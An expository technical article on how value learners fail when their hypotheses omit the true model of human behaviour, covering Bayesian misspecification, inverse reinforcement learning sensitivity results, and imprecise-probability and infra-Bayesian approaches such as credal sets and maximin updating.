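# Infra-Bayesian and imprecise-probability approaches to learning human values when the true model is missing

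## What goes wrong when a value learner's hypotheses leave out the truth?

Value learning is the problem of getting a machine to work out what people want from evidence about them, mostly their choices, and then act on the result. Researchers took it up because writing down a goal by hand is hard to do well for any complicated task. Much of the theory is Bayesian. A designer gives the learner a list of hypotheses about what a person might value and how that person behaves, assigns each a probability, and lets the evidence shift the probabilities. The guarantees for such a learner require the truth to be on the list.

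Infra-Bayesianism, a research programme of Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, tries to weaken that condition. It belongs to a family of methods that replace a single probability distribution with a set of them, called a credal set, and judge a plan by its worst expected result over the set. The case for these methods depends on how badly an ordinary Bayesian learner fails when its hypotheses leave out the truth, and on whether adding more hypotheses would fix the problem.

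### From choices to values

A Bayesian value learner starts with candidate reward functions. Each one, written r, assigns a number to every option according to how much the person would value it. The prior gives each candidate a starting probability. To learn anything from behaviour, the learner also needs a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the Boltzmann model, which *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses for several kinds of human feedback at once:

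P(the person chooses c, given r) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), where the sum runs over all available options c′.

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they pick the best option nearly every time. With only two options A and B, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing A equal β times the reward gap r(A) − r(B). Chatbot developers use this version when they fit a reward model to human comparisons of two answers. For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, the learner replaces r(c) with the total future reward the person can expect after taking an action, and the task is called inverse reinforcement learning. In every version, the learner applies Bayes' rule, so the posterior probability of a reward function is proportional to its prior probability times the probability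 it gives to the observed choices.

Realizability is the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses is the true environment, including the human in it. The Bayesian version, called a grain of truth, is that the prior gives the truth a probability above zero. Misspecification means that no hypothesis is true. A value learner can be misspecified because its hypotheses omit the right reward function, or because they include it but combine it with a wrong model of human choice.

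A learner can end up predicting well even if it gives the true hypothesis only a tiny starting probability, w. Its overall prediction is a weighted average over its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to any sequence of events is at least w times the probability under the truth. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's excess surprise, added up over all time, cannot exceed ln(1/w). If w is one in a million, this limit is about 14 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural), however long the learner runs. Because the total is bounded, the learner must eventually predict well. If w = 0, the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing.

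A learner predicts in order to act, and the usual measure of how well it acts is regret, the reward a benchmark policy would collect minus the reward the learner collects. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history, and the benchmark is ordinarily the best policy for the true environment. If regret over T rounds grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero, which means the learner has learned enough to match the benchmark's average reward in the long run.

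### A learner that becomes sure of the wrong answer

In a small constructed example, a person chooses repeatedly between A and B, and the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses, neither of which is true. Under the first, A is much better, so the person picks A 90% of the time. Under the second, B is slightly better, so the person picks A 40% of the time. In fact, A is slightly better, and the person picks it 60% of the time.

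Each time the person picks A, the odds in favour of "A is much better" rise by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Each time the person picks B, those odds fall by a factor of 0.6/0.1, or 6. Ten typical choices contain six As and four Bs. The As multiply the odds by about 130 and the Bs divide them by 1,296, which leaves a shift of ten to one towards "B is slightly better". Forty more choices in the same proportion bring the odds to nearly 100,000 to 1.

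The general rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise per observation from predicting with a given model instead of the true one. For a true probability p and a predicted probability q, it equals p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)). Here it is 0.311 nats for "A is much better" and 0.081 nats for "B is slightly better". The posterior therefore moves towards the wrong answer by about 0.23 nats per choice on average. Over fifty choices this adds up to 11.5 nats, which gives the factor of 100,000 (about e^11.5). A prior that favoured "A is much better" by a thousand to one would be overturned after about thirty choices.

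Bayesian updating correctly settles on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the facts, and 40% is closer to 60% than 90% is. But the hypothesis with the closest predictions can still lead to the wrong choice between A and B. More data makes the learner more certain of the 40% hypothesis. If it acts on this posterior, it hands over B every time, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

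Suppose instead that one of the learner's reward hypotheses is correct and A really is much better, but the person chooses more erratically than the learner assumes, with a β less than a fifth of the assumed value. That person would also pick A 60% of the time. This failure is in some ways worse, since the true reward function is on the list and the learner still rejects it at 100,000 to 1, because the learner's model of how the person chooses is wrong.

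In practice, a learner would probably have more than two hypotheses. If it had a third, on which the person picks A 60% of the time, that hypothesis would lead "B is slightly better" by nearly 58 to 1 on average after fifty choices. Letting the reward gap take any value would be better still. This works when the learner is estimating a single number, but it may not work when the learner is modeling people.

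### How much damage a slightly wrong model of people can do

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the most thorough theoretical answer, and it is discouraging. In the simplest setting, the learner has an incorrect model of how the person behaves, but it considers every possible reward function and sees the person's policy exactly, as if from unlimited data. It then picks a reward function that would produce this policy if its behavioural model were correct. Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the inferred reward ranks all policies exactly as the true one does, 0.5 means the two are nearly unrelated, and 1 means they are opposites.

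One kind of mistake turns out to be harmless. If the person follows the Boltzmann model and the learner merely has the wrong β, it infers a stretched or shrunken copy of the true reward, and the ranking of policies survives. (The learner with two hypotheses had no such luck, since its list did not contain the shrunken copy.)

Skalse and Abate proved that a mistake about the discount rate, by contrast, rules out any guarantee of an error below 0.5, however small the mistake. A person with discount rate γ values a reward one step later at γ times what it would be worth now. Take any function Φ of the state of the world and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to a reward function. For someone who discounts at exactly γ, the added terms telescope along every path and change no decision, so a learner that assumes this γ cannot tell the two reward functions apart. For a person with a slightly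 different γ′, the cancellation is incomplete and leaves (γ − γ′)Φ(next state), a real reward for reaching certain states. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, this leftover reward can outweigh all others even when γ − γ′ is tiny. A similar argument applies to a learner that is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.

Their most general theorem concerns small errors of any kind. For every continuous behavioural model, such as the Boltzmann model, almost exactly opposed reward functions can yield arbitrarily similar policies. So in the worst case, a slight discrepancy between modelled and actual behaviour can nearly reverse the inferred values.

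How seriously to take this depends on how common the bad reward functions are and how much harm the errors do. The theorems establish neither, because they are worst-case results, which show only that such functions exist, and their error scale ignores magnitude. The scale treats a person who barely prefers A and a person who barely prefers B as opposites, even though they behave almost alike and confusing them might do little harm. This is less reassuring than it looks, since a person with strong preferences and a low β also behaves like someone who barely cares. Skalse and Abate mention ruling out the bad reward functions in advance, but they note that the true reward function must be among those that remain, which is again a realizability assumption.

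Experiments give milder results than the theorems. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in a longer companion paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. In other experiments, Freedman and colleagues (2020) gave the learner a wrong idea of which options the person had to choose from, and in some cases the result was catastrophic. The experiments are compatible with the theorems because improvement in the cases tested does not rule out a worst case elsewhere.

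Skalse and Abate think the learner's model of people can't be made correct outside very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would require solving much of cognitive science. People seem to discount the future hyperbolically and are often sensitive to risk, but most models assume a constant discount rate and risk neutrality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier efforts to model people more accurately for value learning also assumed that a person's policy stays fixed over time, which excludes anyone who is still finding out what they like.

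### Evidence from human comparisons

A wrong β is harmless only if the same β holds for every choice. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a single-author preprint, Xing (2026) studies what happens when β varies between comparisons because people have limited attention. People easily spot some differences between two answers but may miss others that matter a lot, such as a subtle factual error. A fifty-fifty split of votes can then mean that the two answers are equally good or that nobody noticed which was better.

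Xing's central example has three items whose true values are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. People prefer A to B about 60% of the time and A to C about 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C about 88% of the time because the difference between those two is obvious. The majority is right about every pair. Yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, because with equal numbers it ranks items by their total wins. B averages 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 wins per round of comparisons and A averages 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, so even unlimited data would not change the ranking.

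Xing tested whether real data have this character using votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two language models. If a single score explained the votes, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A would sum to zero, and likewise around every other loop. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that runs in loops, which no score can represent, came to 4.2% of the total. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and 4.2% or more with probability 0.008.

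So the Bradley–Terry model is false for these votes, but not by much, since the best single score loses 0.0034 bits per comparison. The result weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many people and questions, so the loops could come from the pooling rather than from attention. The test shows misspecification in the kind of data that developers use, but not that anyone has learned a wrong ranking from these votes.

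Xing's other data set allows a cleaner estimate of β because the experimenter knows the right answer and how far apart the options are. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars lay closer to a target angle. The slope of each person's choice curve, which plays the role of β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Given the same one-step difference between options, the least sensitive person would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. These figures are close to the 60% and 90% in the constructed example, where a learner that expected a reliable chooser but observed an erratic one drew the wrong conclusion. The task measures judgments of angle rather than values, so the spread in real preferences could be smaller or larger.

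### When the person is modelling the learner

Better psychology would reduce all of these errors, but it would not help with a different obstacle, which arises when the environment contains agents that reason about the learner. Someone who teaches a household robot what she likes will choose her demonstrations by considering what the robot will conclude from them. A true hypothesis about her must then include her expectations about the robot, which itself has hypotheses about her.

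Game theorists ran into this problem first. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeatedly play the same game, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs, but start out ignorant of each other's strategies. Each player has a prior over what the others might do and plays the best reply to it. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that every player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others really use. They proved that the players then almost surely learn to predict each other's play and come close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing strategy alone.

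The difficulty is that the strategies the others really use are themselves best replies to beliefs, so the set of strategies that players consider possible has to contain the best replies to beliefs over that same set. Small sets can meet this requirement. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose players consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other defects, and defect from then on". The best reply to any belief over these strategies has the same form. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if the set also includes tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, the best reply falls outside the set.

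John Nachbar (1997, 2005) generalized this fragility into the objection that the requirements learning places on sets tend to conflict when the sets are rich enough to be interesting. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, illustrate the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may have to lie outside H. If so, and Bob learns well, his strategy is outside H and Alice has no true hypothesis about him. Alice can't solve this by simulating Bob, because if Bob is also simulating Alice, neither computation finishes.

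For two decades the known solutions were toy cases. That changed with the reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and others introduced in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. This one answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with a probability greater than p?", and T may itself consult the oracle. Without a further rule, this would allow a paradox, because a program could ask the oracle which output it is more likely to give and then give the other one. The reflective oracle avoids the paradox because it may answer at random when the probability equals p exactly. For this program it gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 0 and 1 equally often and neither answer is false.

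With such an oracle, Alice can find a best reply to Bob without simulating him. The strategies computable with the oracle include every ordinary computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs over the whole class, a property that Nachbar's results had made look unattainable. Leike and colleagues used this to give the first general solution. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) repaired and extended it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They constructed a mixed strategy that is itself in the class and gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other strategy in the class gives it. A player who uses this mixture as a prior has a grain of truth about every opponent in the class, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Their strategies are also limit-computable, which means an ordinary program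 can produce approximations that converge on the right answer, though no one can tell at any point how close they are.

This solves the mathematical problem, but it helps less with value learning. Kosoy gives the main reason in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme. There are many different reflective oracles, and the construction works only if all the agents use the same one, so in effect somebody must have coordinated their designs. Wyeth and colleagues concede something close to this when they write that equilibria arise naturally insofar as it is natural to supply the players with a common oracle. Engineers might arrange for machines to share an oracle, but it is hard to see what it would mean for a human being to share one with them.

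A grain of truth is also not always enough for good behaviour. Leike and colleagues showed that when players do not know which game they are in, a player whose prior contains the truth may still never find it. Their example is matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player starts out nearly certain that departing from a particular routine will bring zero reward for ever. The first player therefore repeats heads, heads, tails, the second always plays heads, and they win two thirds and one third of the rounds respectively. The second player could win every round but considers it too dangerous to try anything other than heads. Players who use Thompson sampling, which means acting for a while on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, explore enough to avoid this problem, and both papers prove that they converge in unknown games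 as well.

Realizability would be in doubt even if agents did not reason about one another. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* stresses that a learner with limited computing power can use only hypotheses it is able to compute. It generally can't compute a hypothesis that describes the whole world, including itself, its users and other machines of similar power.

### Competing with the best policy in a class

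Learning theorists have a standard remedy, agnostic learning. It makes no assumption about the environment at all. The designer fixes a class of policies and asks the learner to do nearly as well as the best of them, whatever the world turns out to be. Regret keeps its form, and only the benchmark changes, from the best policy for the true environment to the best policy in the class. In the example with A and B, the class might hold just "always hand over A" and "always hand over B". A learner that could observe how satisfied the person was after each round would soon find that A does better, whatever theory of the person it had started with. (A value learner usually cannot observe this, which is a difficulty of its own.)

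The remedy works best in supervised learning, where a program predicts labels from examples. One labelled example tests every hypothesis in the class, because we can tell what each would have predicted. But Kosoy and Pathak note that even in supervised learning, many natural problems that are computationally easy under realizability become intractable without it.

In reinforcement learning, actions bring rewards and change what happens next. The learner sees what followed from the actions it took, but learns little about the policies it did not follow, which might have led to quite different situations. Even in a bandit problem, where the learner picks one of several options each round and its choices don't affect later rounds, agnostic regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class, according to Kosoy and Pathak. With N policies, T rounds and rewards between 0 and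 1, a bound on the order of √(N·T) is uninformative until T exceeds N, because regret can't exceed T anyway. For infinite classes, there are impossibility results.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses a password game to show how quickly N can become unmanageable. The agent types binary digits into a terminal and receives a reward only if all of them are right; a wrong password sends it back to the start. With twenty digits, there are about a million policies of the form "type this string". Only one of them earns the reward, and a learner needs about half a million attempts on average to find it. No strategy does better, because each failed attempt rules out only one string. Realistic problems have more structure than a password, but an agnostic guarantee cannot assume any.

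According to Kosoy and Pathak, agnostic reinforcement learning usually requires an intractable amount of data, and good bounds are known only for very simple problems. Irreversible mistakes make the problem worse, since a learner that has to try things out may not get a second attempt. Realizability assumes too much about people, but agnostic learning assumes so little that it guarantees almost nothing, so Kosoy and Pathak use an intermediate assumption. They still require one hypothesis in the class to be true, but they make this easier to satisfy by letting a hypothesis leave part of the environment unspecified. Such a hypothesis assigns each action a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions over outcomes, instead of a single distribution.

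## How do credal sets represent uncertainty, and what breaks when they are updated?

A credal set is a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means it includes every weighted average of its members. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the name and argued for convexity, and the statistician Peter Walley developed much of the theory in a 1991 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold an ordinary probability distribution.

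The usual argument for credal sets is that a single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in half of a thousand tosses will put the probability of heads near 1/2, but so might someone who has just picked up a bent coin and has no reason to favour either side. Credal sets can distinguish these cases. The set for the tested coin contains a single distribution, while the set for the bent coin might include every probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.6, or from 0 to 1. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, so its uncertainty about which is right is Knightian.

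The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value under any distribution in the set, and the upper expectation is its largest. If the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, a bet that pays 1 on heads has a lower expectation of 0.3 and a bet that pays 1 on tails has a lower expectation of 0.4. These add up to only 0.7, although the two bets together pay exactly 1. Walley interpreted the lower expectation as the highest price at which the agent is willing to buy a bet, and the upper expectation as the lowest price at which it is willing to sell. The two prices are equal for an agent with a single distribution, but with a set they can differ, and the agent may decline to trade at prices in between.

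### Ellsberg's urn and the case for maximin

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single distribution can explain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. For the same prize, many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they were maximizing expected winnings, the first preference would mean that red is more probable than black, and the second would mean the opposite, since yellow adds the same probability to both bets.

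A credal set can explain both choices. Red has probability 1/3, black has some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has 2/3 − b. The lower expectation of a bet is 1/3 on red and 0 on black. It is 2/3 on "black or yellow", whatever b is, but only 1/3 on "red or yellow", because there may be no yellow balls. An agent that follows maximin, choosing the option with the highest lower expectation, therefore makes the same choices as these people.

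Experimenters have found this pattern many times, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later work in which it was rarer than people usually assume. It also reports a rival explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, that people may avoid the black bet out of habitual suspicion, because in ordinary life a person who offers a bet often knows something about the odds. Ordinary probabilities can model this suspicion.

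Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied the axioms for maximin in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They keep most of the assumptions of standard decision theory. Preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. But they weaken the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which one the agent prefers.

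Ellsberg's urn shows why maximin requires dropping the independence axiom. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, so a maximin agent is indifferent between them. Suppose a fair coin toss mixes each bet with a bet on black. The black bet is unchanged, so its lower expectation is still 0. The yellow bet becomes a mixture with an expected value of ½(2/3 − b) + ½b = 1/3, whatever the unknown proportion b of black balls. The agent now prefers the yellow-black mixture, but independence requires it to remain indifferent.

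Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option pays the same in every state, since a constant raises or lowers every expectation equally and hedges nothing. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, by which an agent that is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much. Preferences that satisfy all of this rank each option f by

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

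where u is a utility function and C a closed convex set of distributions. If the agent is not indifferent between everything, its preferences determine C uniquely. The theorem thus derives the set from the agent's choices, and a wide set could reflect a cautious temperament as well as a lack of evidence.

### Other ways to choose

Other decision rules use the same sets and can lead to quite different choices. Suppose a second urn holds only black and yellow balls in unknown proportion, so the probability p of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent has four options.

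| Option | Pays on black | Pays on yellow | Lower expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Bet on yellow | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Sure thing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Compromise | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Maximin selects the sure thing. An option's regret under a distribution is how far it falls short of the best option for that distribution. Minimax regret selects the compromise because its largest regret is the smallest.

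E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. The bet on black is best when p is above 3/8 and the bet on yellow when p is below it. Even at p = 3/8, where both are worth 3.75, the compromise is worth 3.5 and the sure thing 3, so this rule discards the two options that maximin and minimax regret recommend. Maximality is the most permissive. As *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) defines it, one option beats another only if the lower expectation of the difference between them is positive. No option in the table beats another in this sense, so all four survive. (An option that paid 2 on either colour would go, because the sure thing is better by 1 under every distribution.)

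Part of the disagreement disappears if the agent may randomize. Betting on black with probability 3/8 and on yellow with probability 5/8 has an expected payoff of 3.75 whichever ball comes up, which is better than the sure thing. Reversing the two probabilities gives an expected payoff of 6.25 if black comes up and 2.25 if yellow does, which is better than the compromise.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives conditions that characterize E-admissibility and others that characterize maximality, so axioms do not single out maximin. But both rules can permit several options, and an algorithm has to choose one. Minimax regret ranks the options, but the ranking depends on which options are available. If the bet on yellow is withdrawn, the largest regrets become 3 for the bet on black, 7 for the sure thing and 4 for the compromise, so the agent switches from the compromise to the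 bet on black. Maximin ranks each option by its lower expectation, which does not depend on the alternatives. This is a practical reason to prefer maximin, despite the common complaint that it is too cautious.

### A preference that reverses

The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. This can lead a maximin agent to abandon a plan that was optimal when the agent made it.

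Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw a ball and tell the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 1. If it isn't, the agent must bet on red or black, and wins 1 if the bet is right. Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which guarantees expected winnings of 2/3. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which guarantees only 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

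It then learns that the ball is not yellow. Under the distribution in which black has probability b, the probability of red becomes

(1/3) / (1/3 + b) = 1 / (1 + 3b).

Red's probability is 1 if b = 0 and falls to 1/3 if b = 2/3. Black's probability rises from 0 to 2/3 over the same range. The lowest probability is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red.

Learning that the ball was "not yellow" should not have changed the plan, because the plan applied only in that case. An agent that foresees the switch knows it will actually follow the plan worth 1/3, so before the draw it would pay up to 1/3 to have someone bind it to the bet on black.

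The reversal comes from the distribution with b = 0, in which all 60 uncertain balls are yellow. Under that distribution, the plan to bet on black wins two thirds of the time, but every win comes from a yellow ball. Conditioning on "not yellow" discards those wins and leaves a distribution under which black is never drawn. The infra-Bayesian update removes the reversal by keeping track of the value on the branch that did not happen.

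The reversal also occurs with a less extreme set. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use an urn in which a third of the balls have a known colour and the probability of each of the other two colours ranges from 1/4 to 5/12. If yellow again pays 1 under both bets, the minimum expected payoff beforehand is 2/3 for betting on the uncertain colour and 7/12 for betting on the known colour. After learning "not yellow", these minimums become 3/7 and 4/9.

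An agent that chooses as people do in Ellsberg's original problem can't both attend only to what can still happen (which economists call consequentialism) and stick to its earlier plans (dynamic consistency). Its choices commit it to betting on black if yellow would have paid 1 and on red if yellow would have paid nothing. Once it learns that the ball is not yellow, it faces the same bets in both cases. A consequentialist agent must then bet the same way in both, so it breaks its plan in one of them.

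Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism. They condition only some of the distributions in the set, selected according to the available options and what the agent chose beforehand. In their example, the rule drops the distributions that would lead the agent to abandon its plan. When they add a hedging option to both versions of the problem, the two updated sets have no distribution in common, so the agent's belief after the same news depends on what yellow would have paid.

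Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider kept consequentialism and restricted the set instead. They proved that maximin preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular, according to *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020). Roughly, a rectangular set can be built stage by stage by combining all its marginal and conditional probabilities, as *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) explains.

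Ellsberg's set is not rectangular, and making it rectangular loses information. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not yellow". A rectangular set must allow every value of one with every value of the other, so the overall probability of red runs from 1/9 to 1. The agent no longer knows that a third of the balls are red, which was the only thing it knew for certain. The lowest probability of "black or yellow" is now 0, while that of "red or yellow" is still 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on red from the start and is consistent because it no longer makes Ellsberg's choices.

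People seem to face the same conflict. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), subjects chose bets on a variant of Ellsberg's urn before and after a signal. Most of those who were neutral towards unknown odds satisfied both principles, while most of those who disliked unknown odds violated at least one.

### Sets that widen and sets that never narrow

An observation can also make a credal set less informative, which is called dilation. Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a claim X that the agent knows little about. A friend who knows whether X is true writes the true statement, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, then covers the coin so that the agent can't tell which side is heads. Suppose the agent's probability for X ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Before the toss, its probability for heads is exactly 1/2.

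The coin lands with "X" showing. That side is heads if and only if X is true, so the probability of heads is now the probability of X, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If "not X" had come up, the probability of heads would have been one minus the probability of X, which covers the same range. Before the toss, a bet that cost 0.4 and paid 1 on heads had an expected profit of 0.1. After either result, its lower expectation is a loss of 0.3, so a maximin agent turns it down. The agent can predict this and would pay a little not to look at the coin, whereas free information never lowers expected reward for an agent with a single distribution.

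White objects that an agent who knows it will soon be unsure about heads, whatever it sees, should be unsure already. Defenders reply that each probability function in the set updates coherently, since its present probability for heads is the average of its possible future ones. The set after seeing "X" also differs from the set after seeing "not X", even though the range for heads is the same. A function that gives X a high probability moves towards heads after "X" and towards tails after "not X". This answers the charge of incoherence, but a maximin agent would still pay to avoid seeing the evidence.

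Inertia is the opposite failure, in which the set is so wide that evidence does not narrow it. In the earlier example, the two hypotheses are that a person picks A 90% or 40% of the time. Ten As in a row multiply the odds for the 90% hypothesis by about 3,300. If the agent's priors for that hypothesis range from 0.01 to 0.99, the lower end rises to about 0.97. But if they range from 0 to 1, the posteriors do too, because Bayes' rule can't change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Excluding only 0 and 1 would not help, since for any finite amount of evidence, some priors are close enough to 0 to outweigh it.

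Walley accepted this result as what one should expect from a prior that contains no information. But he also argued that an ignorant agent should have such a prior. An ignorant agent should treat all outcomes alike, and its probability for an event should not depend on how finely it divides the other possibilities. He proved that only the vacuous model, which lets the probability of every uncertain event range from 0 to 1, meets both conditions.

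His solution was near-ignorance, in which the agent has vacuous beliefs about the next outcome but not about every feature of the process that generates it. The best-known example is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which uses every Dirichlet prior with a fixed weight s. After n observations, m of them of type A, the probability that the next is A ranges from m/(n + s) to (m + s)/(n + s). With s = 2, this range is 0 to 1 before any data and 0.5 to 0.67 after six As in ten observations.

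### When the thing to be learned is hidden

Near-ignorance works in that example because the agent sees the outcomes directly. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proves that near-ignorance can fail when the agent sees only imperfect signs of the outcomes.

In this setting, a hidden variable X takes one of finitely many values in each case, independently and with the same unknown chances θ. The agent never observes X, only a signal S that depends on θ through X alone. It knows the probability of each signal given each value of X, and it wants to learn some bounded continuous function f(θ), such as the chance that X takes a particular value. The prior set is vacuous about f, which means that the lower and upper expectations of f are the smallest and largest values f can take.

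The theorem treats the upper and lower expectations of f separately. If the probability of the observed data is positive at every θ where f reaches its maximum, and varies continuously with θ near those points, then the upper expectation of f after the data is still that maximum. Under the same conditions at the points where f reaches its minimum, the lower expectation stays at the minimum. So if the data have positive probability under every θ, and this probability is continuous in θ, an agent whose prior was vacuous about a function remains vacuous about it, however much data the agent collects.

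The reason is much the same as for inertia. For the upper expectation of f to equal its maximum, the set must contain priors that put nearly all their weight close to the points where f is largest. Near those points, the data have probability at least c > 0. If a prior puts only weight δ elsewhere, the updated weight elsewhere is at most about δ/c. The set contains priors with δ far smaller than c, however small c is, so this bound can be made as close to zero as we like.

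Piatti and colleagues illustrate this with a medical test that is sometimes wrong. Any mixture of healthy and ill people could produce any series of results, so a near-ignorant agent learns nothing about how common the disease is, even if the test is wrong only once in a million times. They show that in the imprecise Dirichlet model, the upper probability of a value drops below 1 only if the agent sees a signal that the value could never produce, and the lower probability rises above 0 only if it sees a signal that no other value could produce.

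Human values fit this description. Suppose each person in a large population values either A or B more and chooses the one they value more 90% of the time, and a learner observes one choice from each of a million people. If 80% of them choose A, a learner with a single uniform prior will conclude that about 87.5% value A more. For a near-ignorant learner, the probability that the next person values A more will still range from 0 to 1. The Boltzmann model has the same effect at any finite β, because it gives every option nonzero probability whatever the person values.

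Leaving out the nearly dogmatic priors solves this problem. If the set's initial probability that the next person values A more ran from 0.01 to 0.99 in a Dirichlet model with s = 2, a million choices would make the differences between its members negligible, but the agent would no longer be near-ignorant. Piatti and colleagues conclude that statisticians should look for very weak prior beliefs that are still stronger than near-ignorance. A value learner therefore cannot replace assumptions about people by making its credal set as wide as possible.

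### Does imprecise belief lead to bad decisions?

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argued that credal sets can lead an agent to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias and is offered two bets on the same toss, one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each has an expected value somewhere between −10 and 15, so refusing either one seems permissible. But an agent that refuses both gives up a guaranteed profit of 5. Elga claimed that no decision rule for credal sets could forbid this, but withdrew the claim after others produced one that does.

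A maximin agent refuses both bets only if it judges each in isolation. If it compares whole plans, accepting both guarantees a gain of 5, refusing both gives 0, and accepting just one risks a loss of 10. The agent will also follow through after accepting the first bet, because taking the second turns a possible loss of 10 into a certain gain of 5. As with the urn, the agent does well if it evaluates each choice together with the rest of the plan.

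Some critics object that a credal set with sharp boundaries is still too precise. If 0.5 is an arbitrary probability for a bent coin, then 0.3 and 0.6 are arbitrary bounds, and one could go on to sets of sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers pragmatically that a model should be only as complicated as its use requires. Taking a probability-weighted average of the set's members would not help, because the result is a single distribution, which can't reproduce Ellsberg's choices.

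Imprecise probabilities are also hard to grade. A strictly proper scoring rule grades forecasters with single probabilities so that they expect the best score only if they report what they believe. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule that assigns a single number can do this for imprecise probabilities. Later authors have proposed weaker standards, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open.

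*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to compare several ways of updating. Players bet on a coin of unknown bias over 1,000 rounds. In each round they see four new tosses, then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain, at a randomly chosen price. The benchmark player is an ordinary Bayesian with a flat prior. The imprecise player has a set of priors that give heads initial probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, and it conditions each prior on the tosses. It chooses bets by weighting the best case 3/4 and the worst case 1/4, a rule that had worked better than the others in earlier tests.

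The imprecise player earned less than the ordinary Bayesian when the coin was strongly biased, and none of the decision rules tested closed the gap overall. One round shows why. After eight heads in nine tosses, with a bet on heads priced at 0.7, the Bayesian assigns heads a probability of 0.82 and bets on heads. The imprecise player's probability for heads still ranges from 0.08 to 0.98, and under its decision rule it bets on tails.

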